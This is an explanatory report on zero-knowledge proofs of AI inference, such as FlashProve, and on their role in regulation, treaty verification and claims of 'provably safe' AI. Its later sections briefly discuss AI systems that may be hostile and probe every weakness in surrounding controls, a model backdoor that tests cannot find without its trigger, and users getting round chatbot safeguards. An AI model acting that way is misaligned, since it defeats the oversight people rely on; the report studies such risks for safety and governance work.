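Scher and Thiergart also use "zero-knowledge" more loosely than cryptographers do. They apply it to a tamper-resistant processor that watches an AI chip without leaking sensitive information, and to an AI inspector that both sides trust to examine a model and report only its conclusion. Either might keep secrets well, but neither offers soundness in the mathematical sense, because the guarantee depends on the processor resisting tampering or on the AI inspector being honest and competent. "Zero-knowledge verification" in a policy document may therefore involve no cryptographic proof.

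### What four laws require

The EU AI Act already places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, were postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

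The table compares some of the main duties with what a proof of execution could contribute.

| Duty | Law | Could a proof support it? | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess a high-risk system after a substantial change | EU AI Act | Yes: the served weights are still the assessed ones | Whether a change counts as substantial; changes outside the proved model |
| Keep automatic logs of a high-risk system | EU AI Act | Yes: a logged output came from the committed model and the logged input | Whether the log is complete |
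| Test the most capable models, including with deliberate attacks | EU AI Act | In part: the committed model got the reported score | Whether the tests were demanding enough |
| Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | SB 53 | In part: test results in the report belong to the released model | Whether the rest of the report is true |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | SB 315 | In part: the audited version is the served version | Everything the auditor has to judge |
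| Assess and reduce severe risks | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | No | Whether the company found the risks and did enough about them |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | SB 53, RAISE Act | No | Whether the safeguards are adequate and staff apply them |
| Report serious incidents | EU AI Act, SB 53 (15 days), RAISE Act (72 hours) | No, though a proof could help trace an output to a model | Whether the company noticed the incident and reported it in time |
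| Protect the model against theft | EU AI Act | No | Whether anyone has a copy; a thief could make valid proofs with stolen weights |
| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 | No | How the company treats its staff |

The useful entries are mostly about proving that the version now in service is the one somebody assessed. This matters because a test result loses much of its value once the provider can change the model unseen. The proof also has to cover the safeguards, many of which are separate programs outside the model. Ansari says that Amazon sells its output filter as an optional layer, while OpenAI's moderation tool is a service that the customer has to call. A company could serve the approved weights with the filter switched off, and every proof about the weights would still be valid. If the proved statement included the filter, an auditor would know that it had run, but not how many dangerous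 answers it had let through.

For domestic regulators, proofs are more a convenience than a necessity, because a government with authority over a company can demand documents, question employees and send an auditor to look at the weights. For domestic regulation, Ansari relies mainly on controls that vendors already operate, such as customer identification, licences and limits on use.

### Rivals who will not share weights

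The best case for proofs in governance concerns parties who have no such authority over each other. As Baker and colleagues note, a state may refuse to restrain its own AI development if it can't tell whether others are doing the same. Neither side would hand over its weights so the other could check. Companies face a smaller version of this problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that OpenAI has seen possible benefits in a coordinated slowdown at "critical junctures", and that leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would rather slow down together than alone.

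Suppose two rival states agree that each will release a powerful chatbot to the public only after it has passed certain tests. State A could then do the following:

1. It commits to the model's weights.
2. It has the committed model tested under a procedure for confidential evaluation that both states accept.
3. After the release, State B sends the chatbot ordinary prompts through accounts that State A can't recognise, and later picks some of the answers.
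4. State A proves that each of those answers came from the committed weights.

State B learns that the chatbot it used is the one that passed, and State A keeps its weights secret. Both states know exactly what the proofs will reveal before they sign, which makes the check easier to accept than an open-ended inspection. The check can also be inexpensive. At the upper figure for FlashProve, 95 times the cost of inference, proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 1 per cent to the computing bill.

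Secure hardware could in principle support the same claim, but Baker and colleagues note that the verifier may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips, especially when the two states are the United States and China. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure-computing technology. A flaw in a chip's design usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million top-end AI chips would cost around $120 billion. By contrast, State B can check a cryptographic proof on its own computers with software its own experts have examined.

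Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also argue from history that the tools for checking an AI agreement have to exist before negotiations begin. Inspectors check compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any verification system. The examples don't support so strong a conclusion, since governments signed the biological convention without such tools, but the argument is a sensible reason to start the research early.

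The check in the example works because State B can use the chatbot. It would not work for a model that State A keeps for its army or its own researchers, unless State A declared the model and let State B choose from its records. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts. One confirms that a state's declarations about its use of AI chips are true, and the other looks for uses and data centres that it has not declared. A proof can help only with the first part, because it cannot detect runs that nobody reported. None of the six main layers of verification that they recommend is a zero-knowledge proof. Three use security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power consumption. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

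Ansari likewise rates zkML as "supporting" in a treaty, the highest rating it gets in any of the study's four settings. Under voluntary industry self-regulation, it is rated "blocked", because a group of companies without an independent certifier has no verifier that everyone trusts. Anyone can check a zkML proof, but somebody still has to confirm which model a commitment to secret weights belongs to, and two rival states would have to agree on who does this.

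## Reading a claim against a specification: the example of FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare published FlashProve, a prototype that proves an output came from a committed model. They released a technical report, a protocol specification, working code, and formal proofs that do not yet cover the code that actually runs. Readers can therefore check claims about FlashProve against what it does. To do so, they need to find the statement it proves, the test conditions, and the kinds of request it cannot handle.

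In the summary of its post, Anthropic wrote that proofs of inference let a provider "prove that each response was produced by that model". It also described the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", which Constantin (2026) quoted prominently in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The two statements are compatible, because the first is a broad claim about the technique and the second is a modest one about the current state of the research. It would be a mistake to read the first as a description of FlashProve.

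### One commitment, then a proof for each request

The provider prepares once for each model and then makes a separate proof for each request. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an account of the technical report by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, gives the sequence:

1. The provider encodes the model's weights and computes the commitment. It keeps a file of about 2 GB for making later proofs.
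2. The customer downloads the commitment and some accompanying proofs, about 6.5 MB in all.
3. The provider answers a request in the ordinary way and keeps a full record of it.
4. Later, separate hardware recomputes the answer, notes the result of every multiplication, rounding and non-linear step, and turns these notes into a proof.
5. The customer runs the verifier on the commitment, the input, the output and the proof.

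One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec. A service that proved a million requests a day would use it up in about 16 days, and its customers would then need assurance that the next commitment binds it to the same weights.

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that Meta has published. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its mixture layers, a router sends every token to one of 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and one further block processes all tokens. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion weights. FlashProve's prover records only the experts that ran, so its workload grows with those 17 billion weights and not with all 400 billion. It also has to prove that the router chose correctly, because otherwise a provider could use experts that the router would not have selected and still pass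 the check.

The proof hides the weights, the intermediate results and the choice of experts, but not the architecture. The weights take up about 232 GB, far more than fits on one graphics processor, so the prover keeps them in ordinary memory and loads them in pieces.

Most of the checking relies on sumcheck, a method that lets a verifier confirm the total of a very long sum without adding it up. It suits neural networks because a matrix multiplication consists of long sums. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. One request involves about 2,000 sumchecks, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), a news item on the Chinese site DoNews.

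Take the formula h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy. The prover claims that its values add up to 11 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. (The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6.)

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result, a formula in x: 2 + 7x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4. The formula gives 30, so the prover now has to defend the number 30.
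3. The prover sends h(4, y), which is 9 + 12y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 9 and 21, and confirms that they add up to 30.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 10. The formula gives 129, and the verifier confirms that h(4, 10) is also 129.

A prover that falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so for almost any random x the prover would have to defend another false number, and the last step would expose it. With 30 variables instead of two, the sum has about a billion terms, but the procedure takes only 30 rounds. When the formula contains secret weights, the verifier can't work out the last value alone, so the prover supplies it, along with evidence that it agrees with the commitment.

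FlashProve builds its commitments from hash functions. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this offers security against quantum computers. That could matter to an auditor who has to rely on a proof stored ten years earlier.

### What the test measured

Anthropic made the proofs on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor from Nvidia, and 24 CPU cores. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes. The prover processed about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 MB. Checking it without a graphics processor took about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on one.

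That last figure depends on handling requests in batches. A single request took about 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens a second, which is the rate a customer who urgently needs one proof would get. A batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, far less than 24 times as long, because the requests share part of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. Batches of 64 were slightly faster, at 123 tokens a second, but Razzaq notes that, according to the project's performance guide, they are unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

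The figure also counts mostly input tokens. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt, and the rest of the 1,024 tokens were input that the prover had to process. The batch of 24 proofs therefore certified 24 output tokens in almost four minutes. In a further test, the proofs checked every token of the reply, and 智东西 reports no measurable increase in the time. Counting only the reply tokens, the speed was then 39.1 tokens a second, which suggests replies of about 360 tokens. This second figure is a better measure of how much text the system can certify, though neither figure measures how fast a chatbot answers.

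Anthropic measured the overhead of 70 to 95 times against vLLM, a common program for serving language models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per processor, proving 24 requests took about 72 times as long as vLLM's prefill for the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. Prefill is the stage in which a model processes all its input tokens in parallel. Writing a reply one token at a time takes more processor time per token, so the overhead relative to the total time for serving a long reply should be lower than these figures.

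Each proof in a batch of 24 uses about nine seconds of H100 time, which costs less than one cent if the processor rents for $3 an hour. It is also thousands of times larger than the text it covers. A service that proved a million such requests a day would need about 108 H100s running continuously and would produce nearly 19 terabytes of proofs daily. That would be excessive for casual chat but could be reasonable for mortgage decisions.

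### What falls outside the proof

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, or roughly 750 English words for the input and reply combined. The most capable models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A buyer could get a proof for a short question or for sorting a customer's complaint into a category, but not for a contract review or a long session with a coding agent. The input also includes any instructions the provider adds, so long hidden instructions could use up the limit before the customer types anything. The provider would also have to disclose these instructions, because the verifier needs the input.

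The limit affects a use that Anthropic itself proposes. Before releasing software, a provider might prove that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a patch and found none. At 1,024 tokens per proof, this would take about 977 proofs. One H100 could make them in two and a half hours, and they would fill about 18 GB. But they would certify 977 short attempts, each made without access to the others, and many patches would not fit into the window. A model that could read the whole program might well find a flaw that all of these attempts missed.

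Another restriction is that FlashProve can only prove that a token had the highest score of those the model could have chosen at that point. Most chat services choose partly at random, so an honest provider will often send a token with the second- or third-highest score, for which FlashProve has no proof. Solberg's Sable can cover random choices. Buyers can usually switch the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* warns that hosted models still do not give the same answer every time at that setting. Always taking the top-scoring token is acceptable, and often preferable, for extracting dates from invoices or running a fixed test, but it would change a product such as a writing assistant.

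The proof also concerns a particular version of Maverick. The team took weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits each and converted them into a model that calculates in integers. Providers normally serve a floating-point version, and the two can disagree. In an example from Anthropic, the floating-point model gives a boiling time of 7 minutes and the integer model gives 8. A customer who finds such a mismatch can't tell from it whether somebody has tampered with the reply or the two versions merely round differently, so a dishonest provider can blame rounding. The buyer can prevent this by requiring in the contract that the provider serve the committed version, and should ask for new test results for that version.

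Finally, the proof comes after the reply, so customers may act on a malicious answer before they find out. A later proof also can't recover secrets that an attacker has leaked through the replies. The delay hardly matters for an audit, a refund or a dispute, but it matters a great deal for a program that transfers money as soon as the model approves. Such a program could wait for the proof, but making and checking it would take about 75 seconds, plus the time to send the file, even if the provider proved that request immediately and by itself.

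A customer can't run FlashProve on a service unless the provider publishes a commitment and keeps records for proving. Anthropic released the prototype for researchers to reproduce and improve. 智东西 found people on the social network X asking who would pay for proofs at such a price.

### How the cost came down

The first zkSNARK for a classifier of full-resolution photographs appeared only in 2022. Language models are much larger, and until this year many researchers considered proofs for the largest ones impractical. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) describes the best systems as "thousands of times slower than vanilla inference" and calls proofs "infeasible for large models". It cites zkLLM, a system from 2024, as evidence.

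The judgement looked reasonable even in the summer. In July, Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, a leading system for proving the outputs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds GPT-2 needed to produce the reply.

Using more than 16 threads did not reduce the proving time further, because the threads spent their time waiting for data from memory. Memory use was also a problem, rising from about 240 GB for 64 tokens to 532 GB for 256. Sanjaya and colleagues therefore split the proof into parts, each covering some of the model's layers or some of the input. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so a prover can't end one part with one set of values and begin the next with another. The parts can then run at the same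 time. Their system, zkComposer, was up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT. Even that gain, applied to the measurement above, would leave an overhead of more than 200 times.

Companies were meanwhile moving on to newer models. Lagrange announced that its software, DeepProve, had proved an output of Google's Gemma 3. In August, the Israeli company Attestable published a speed of 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on a sequence of about 16,000 tokens, which is much longer than FlashProve allows. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Attestable had not said which proof system it used, and that outsiders had no way to repeat the test as of 12 August. It also warns against comparing this speed with an earlier paper's 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights on a single processor core. Dividing one speed by the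 other would give an improvement of several thousand times, but the models and machines were so different that the ratio does not measure progress.

The same warning applies to FlashProve's most impressive comparison, which is with VerInf, an earlier open-source system that had already produced a proof for Maverick. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6 GB file, which took another 17.7 hours to check. FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller. Comparing the file sizes is fairly informative because both systems proved a pass of about 1,000 tokens through Maverick, though 智东西 notes that the proving tasks were not set up identically. The speeds are harder to compare because some of FlashProve's advantage comes from the hardware. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer far less powerful than a server with an H100.

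Overhead relative to ordinary inference is a better measure, because each team compares proving with running the same model. It was about 1,560 times for zkGPT and is now 72 to 94 times for FlashProve and 41 to 50 times for Sable, which does not hide the weights. The baselines still differ, since zkGPT ran on ordinary processors and FlashProve's figure covers only prefill. But these differences are too small to explain a fall from over a thousand to under a hundred, which happened while the models grew from GPT-2 to one with 400 billion weights.

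FlashProve's result of 110 tokens a second depends partly on the kind of model. Maverick uses about 4 per cent of its weights for each token, which reduces the prover's work. A model that used all of its 400 billion weights for every token would require over twenty times as much work, so a buyer should not expect the same speed from it. Batching contributed another factor of about six.

### The claims in the press

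The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan drew the most sweeping conclusion from the release, writing that developers no longer need to trust any central institution. Other outlets were more careful, though several mixed accurate statements with wrong ones. *Anthropic微微发力，AI中转站的天就要塌了？* (2026), from the technology site ifanr (爱范儿), asks in its headline whether the sky is about to fall on China's AI resellers, then explains why it isn't. *Anthropic 杀手级验真系统 FlashProve 正式开源*, from the webmasters' site Chinaz (站长之家), promotes FlashProve as a weapon against developers who repackage an open model and sell it as their own.

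The table compares some of these sentences with the specification and the test.

| Sentence (Chinese texts in translation) | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights invalidates the fingerprint (杨) | Supported | The commitment fixes one exact set of weights |
| 110 tokens a second is the speed of proving, not of chatting (爱范儿) | Supported | The proof comes after the reply |
| "Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary CPU" (Constantin) | Supported with conditions | The test used 24 threads and a request of 1,024 tokens; one thread took 21 seconds |
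| FlashProve "can prove which AI model really answered you" (Constantin) | Supported with conditions | The provider must cooperate, the request must fit the limits, and the buyer must know the right commitment |
| "Each reply then comes with a cryptographic proof" (Constantin) | Supported with conditions | True of the design if a provider chooses to prove every reply and all of them fit the limits |
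| The GPU makes a proof at the same time as each reply (杨) | Unsupported | Separate hardware makes the proof later |
| Checking is up to 5,000 times more efficient than before (杨) | Unsupported | The published checking times differ by a factor of about 3,700, on different machines |
| FlashProve exposes repackaged open models in 17 seconds (站长之家) | Unsupported | The proof does not show who trained the weights |
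| Developers need no longer trust any central institution (Xinzhiyuan) | Unsupported | Somebody still has to vouch for the commitment |

FlashProve's proofs are about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's, and its proving speed is higher by a similar factor. 杨 instead applies the figure of 5,000 to the efficiency of checking, where the time falls from 17.7 hours to 17 seconds, a factor of about 3,700. That gain is still enormous, but a reader who wants to rely on the figure has to know what became 5,000 times better and on which machines.

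The claim about repackaged models confuses two kinds of fraud. If a reseller promises Maverick and serves something smaller, it can't produce valid proofs against Maverick's commitment. But a developer who copies an open model, renames it and calls it original can commit to the copied weights and produce a valid proof for every reply, because the replies do come from those weights. Exposing the copy requires evidence about where the weights came from, such as a comparison with the open model.

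Xinzhiyuan's sentence fails on a similar point. As 爱范儿 explains, a seller might give a customer who paid for model A a valid proof for model B, and only a customer who already knows the genuine commitment to model A will notice. With FlashProve, the customer doesn't have to trust the seller about one calculation, but still has to trust whoever publishes the commitment.

Even a customer with the right commitment may have grounds for complaint. Users often accuse AI companies of secretly making their models worse, and some people on X hoped that FlashProve would end these arguments. 爱范儿 doubts it, because a service can change while its weights stay the same. After the Kimi team released its model K2 Thinking, users reported strangely low benchmark scores, and the team traced a considerable share of the cases to wrong settings for choosing tokens. A proof that covered only the weights would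 have passed in all of those cases, though the users were right that something was wrong. FlashProve's statement also fixes how the model chooses tokens, so it would catch a wrong setting, but only by ruling out random choice altogether.

FlashProve and Sable have superseded the measurements behind the claim that proofs for large models are impossible, so that claim can now mislead a buyer. It would also be misleading to suggest that every reply already carries a proof, because proving takes 72 times the processor time of the work being proved. A provider that keeps 1,000 H100s busy reading prompts would need another 72,000 to prove all of that work, or fewer if it proved only a sample.

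## Testing the words "provably safe"

A provider with enough processors could attach a valid proof to every reply and advertise its model as "provably safe". The truth of that claim would depend on which of three statements the provider meant. In the table, as before, A is the published architecture and W is the committed weights.

| What "provably safe" can mean | Logical statement |
|---|---|
| The provider ran the model correctly | A(W, x₀) = y₀ |
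| The model has a formal property | For all inputs x in a set S, P(x, A(W, x)) is true |
| The deployed system will not cause harm | For all situations s that the system will meet, nothing harmful follows in s |

A proof of inference establishes that the provider ran the model correctly on one input x₀ and got one output y₀.

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves formal properties of programs and, more recently, of neural networks. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification as a precondition, which selects the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the outputs for those inputs must satisfy. The paper calls a model's predictions safe if they violate none of the supplied specifications. It mentions a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, for which one specification could be that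 it never advises a left turn when another aircraft is approaching from the left. A researcher can correctly call the network "provably safe" in this sense without having considered any danger that the specifications leave out.

A formal property must hold for every input in a set S, so proofs of single runs can establish it only if they cover all of S. A language model that recognises 100,000 different tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens, too many for anyone to prove the model's answers one at a time.

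A formal property P supports a claim about harm only if P captures what people mean by harm and somebody works out what happens after the output leaves the computer. "Take two tablets" can be sound or dangerous advice, depending on the tablets and the reader, and the prompt may mention neither. Few engineers would promise that a system will never cause harm, so a realistic claim puts a limit on the probability of harm, which still depends on the circumstances in which people use the system.

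### Ten harmful replies with valid proofs

Suppose a committed model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 of the prompts its customers send, and the provider proves 10,000 replies. About 10 of those replies will be harmful. The number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. The harmful replies will all carry valid proofs, because the model did produce them.

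The provider can truthfully report that it has verified 100 per cent of its replies, whether the model never gives a harmful answer or gives one half the time. To estimate how often the model gives harmful answers, somebody has to read replies and judge them. If a reader checked 3,000 randomly chosen replies and found nothing harmful, the rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would pass such a check only about 5 per cent of the time. The proofs would help by showing that all 3,000 replies came from the same model.

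The provider could also add a filter to the proved statement, so that each proof shows that the model wrote the reply and that the filter classed it as harmless. If the filter catches nine in ten harmful replies, about one of the 10,000 prompts still gets a harmful answer, along with a valid proof that the filter approved it. The proof covers only the filter's verdict, which is a formal property used as a proxy for harm.

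These averages also assume that customers send ordinary prompts. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, as FlashProve requires, an attacker who finds one prompt that produces a harmful answer can resend it and get the same answer each time. For a system that people will attack, a low average rate is therefore much weaker assurance than a proof about all inputs.

### Certificates that cover many inputs at once

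A proof can support a claim about a model's behaviour if the behaviour is a formal property that an algorithm can establish from the weights. The model's owner runs the algorithm, which produces a certificate that the property holds for every input in some region. The owner then proves in zero knowledge that the certificate is correct for the committed weights.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, do this for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same decision. For a model f and an applicant x*, the certificate is a number ε such that

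for all x: if d(x, x*) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*).

Here d measures how different two applicants are, ignoring sensitive attributes such as gender.

Suppose a lender approves an application when 3a + 4b + g is more than 20, where a and b are income and savings on a suitable scale, and g is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. A woman with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 32, which is 12 above the threshold. The distance from her figures to the nearest point where the lender would refuse a woman is that margin divided by the square root of 3² + 4², or 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4. For a man with the same figures, the distance is 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6. The lender therefore approves every applicant of either sex whose figures are less than 2.4 away from hers.

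Now suppose that an applicant loses 15 points for being a man. A man with the same income and savings as the woman scores 17, and the lender refuses him. No value of ε satisfies the definition, so the lender can't truthfully certify its decision about her as fair.

The networks that FairProof handles divide the possible inputs into many regions and apply a different linear formula in each. The algorithm starts in the applicant's region and works outwards until it reaches a boundary where the decision changes. It reports a lower bound on the distance, which is easier to prove than the exact figure. On a set of German loan applications, where the sensitive attribute was whether the applicant was a foreign worker, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and came to 43.5 KB. But the largest network had only two hidden layers, with eight neurons in one and two in the other, and the number of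 regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that works on much larger networks. It certifies local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the model's answer. PANDA fixes the size of the changes in advance and calculates the worst case, so one calculation covers infinitely many possible inputs. In the toy example, if the woman's income and savings may each change by up to 1, her lowest possible score is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, which is still above 20.

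A real network also contains curved functions, so PANDA encloses each curve between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds from layer to layer. For the S-shaped curves common in neural networks, it can confirm that a line stays above the curve by checking at most four points: the two ends of the interval and the points where the curve has the same slope as the line. This reduces the "for all" claim to a short list of inequalities that a proof can cover.

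The largest networks in the tests had 2.9 million parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) and recognised handwritten digits. On one processor core, a proof took between 226 and 334 seconds, depending on the type of curve, and checking it took 10 to 14 seconds. Someone with access to the weights could have run the underlying algorithm in about half a second, so keeping them secret made certification roughly 500 to 700 times slower. FairProof could not run on even the smallest digit network in the comparison.

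*FairZK* (2025) instead calculates a bound on a whole model's fairness from its weights and summary information about the inputs. It proved such a bound for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Zhong and colleagues consider this kind of bound weaker than certificates for individual inputs.

### What a certificate leaves out

These results give "provably robust" and "provably fair" an exact meaning. A certificate covers every input in its region, tested or not, whereas Luck and colleagues showed that a score on a test set can fall sharply on fresh data. A buyer still has to look closely at the region and the property being certified.

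The certified region contains only inputs close to a single input. A lender can issue a certificate with each decision, as Yadav and colleagues intend, but one applicant's certificate guarantees nothing about a very different applicant.

A model can have this property and still give wrong answers, because the property only requires that the answer stay the same under small changes to the input. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that estimates a patient's risk from reported symptoms, where a typing error or a synonym should not change the result. A model that classed every description of a heart attack as low risk would have the property. So would a lending model that refused everyone, since it treats similar people the same way.

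The certificate's protection also depends on how d measures similarity. If d counts postcode as an ordinary attribute, two applicants with the same finances in different districts may be too far apart for the certificate to cover the pair. The lender can then treat them differently, even if the districts differ mainly in the race of their residents.

PANDA's certificates cover an integer version of the network. Zhong and colleagues assume that robustness carries over to the original network, which they supported with tests but did not prove. They ran the tests with non-zero-knowledge variants of the protocols, and expect the zero-knowledge versions to be slower by a small constant factor. The method can also fail to certify a robust network, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a fault.

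Language models are far beyond this range. FlashProve can prove one output of a model with 400 billion weights, about 140,000 times as many as in the largest network PANDA certified. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the benchmarks in the field's main competition range from a few hundred to a few million parameters. They add that choosing which property to verify is also harder for models that generate text, because the output is no longer a simple label.

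### The programme behind the phrase

People were already arguing about "provably safe" AI before companies sold proofs of inference. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AGI was "even feasible". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, turned the phrase into a research programme. They argue that powerful AI systems may be hostile or work for hostile people, and will then look for every weakness in surrounding software and machines. But even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs can be very hard to find, yet a simple program can check them. People could therefore accept a plan from an AI system they do not trust if it came with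 a proof that the plan meets a safety specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and block anything that failed. Graphics processors would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order, would not operate without a proof of safety.

Proofs of inference play almost no part in Tegmark and Omohundro's argument. The proofs they want would cover everything a program can do, and they mention zero-knowledge proofs mainly as one of several things the hardware might check. They also expect that the powerful systems people deploy under their scheme will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A company that proves a language model's outputs were computed correctly can't rely on their argument just because it also uses the words "provably safe".

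Part of their forecast has come true, in that AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. This makes proofs easier to find, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed the programme further, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. They start from the limits of testing. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. In the extreme case, a model can contain a backdoor that efficient tests cannot find without knowing its trigger. A guarantee, they argue, needs three components:

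1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
2. a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
3. a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in every course of events that the world model allows

The guarantee holds only as far as the world model is accurate. In a simple case described by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most q at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1 in 1,000 and n at 1,000, the guaranteed probability is about 37 per cent. A controller that makes one decision a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To guarantee 99.9 per cent over the same period, q would have to be about one in a million.

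Their term "guaranteed" also covers more than proof. It can refer to an upper limit on the probability of harm, or to an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable only with more computing time. Anyone told that a system is "guaranteed safe" in this sense should ask which kind of guarantee it has.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds better than it supports requiring proofs, because regulators approve drugs on statistical evidence from clinical trials.

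### The argument over specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the main difficulty, which is specifying what "safe" means. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The specification can use a simpler measure in place of harm, but that measure may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it.

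In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50 per cent failure rate to about 40 per cent.

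Predicting harm to people is harder still. Dickson argues that a verifier would have to simulate a new virus and the whole body for years to know what the virus would do to someone. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, objects that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality.

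In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answered Dickson that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. A commenter replied that harm to others would still be hard to specify, even if everything involved were software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that it will never send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. The specification would have to describe every other system the program might reach, including undiscovered faults.

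Omohundro later explained in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. He said nobody was proposing to calculate which sequences are safe for humans.

This version is much more practical, but it changes the claim. "The machine makes only sequences on the list" is a formal property. The board judges those sequences to be harmless, and no proof covers that judgement. The 2023 paper describes an AI that would make only designs "provably safe for humans", so the critics had not simply misread the original proposal.

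Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives a different answer in the main text of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. An engineer may only need to know, for example, that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Similarly, a verifier could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. She accepts that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies. The rule also wouldn't prevent all harm, since a virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy a rice crop.

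Ammann's reply makes the programme more credible by limiting its scope. She considers it suitable for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. A seller who calls a chatbot "provably safe" is claiming more than Ammann, a leading advocate of guaranteed safety, thinks the approach can deliver.

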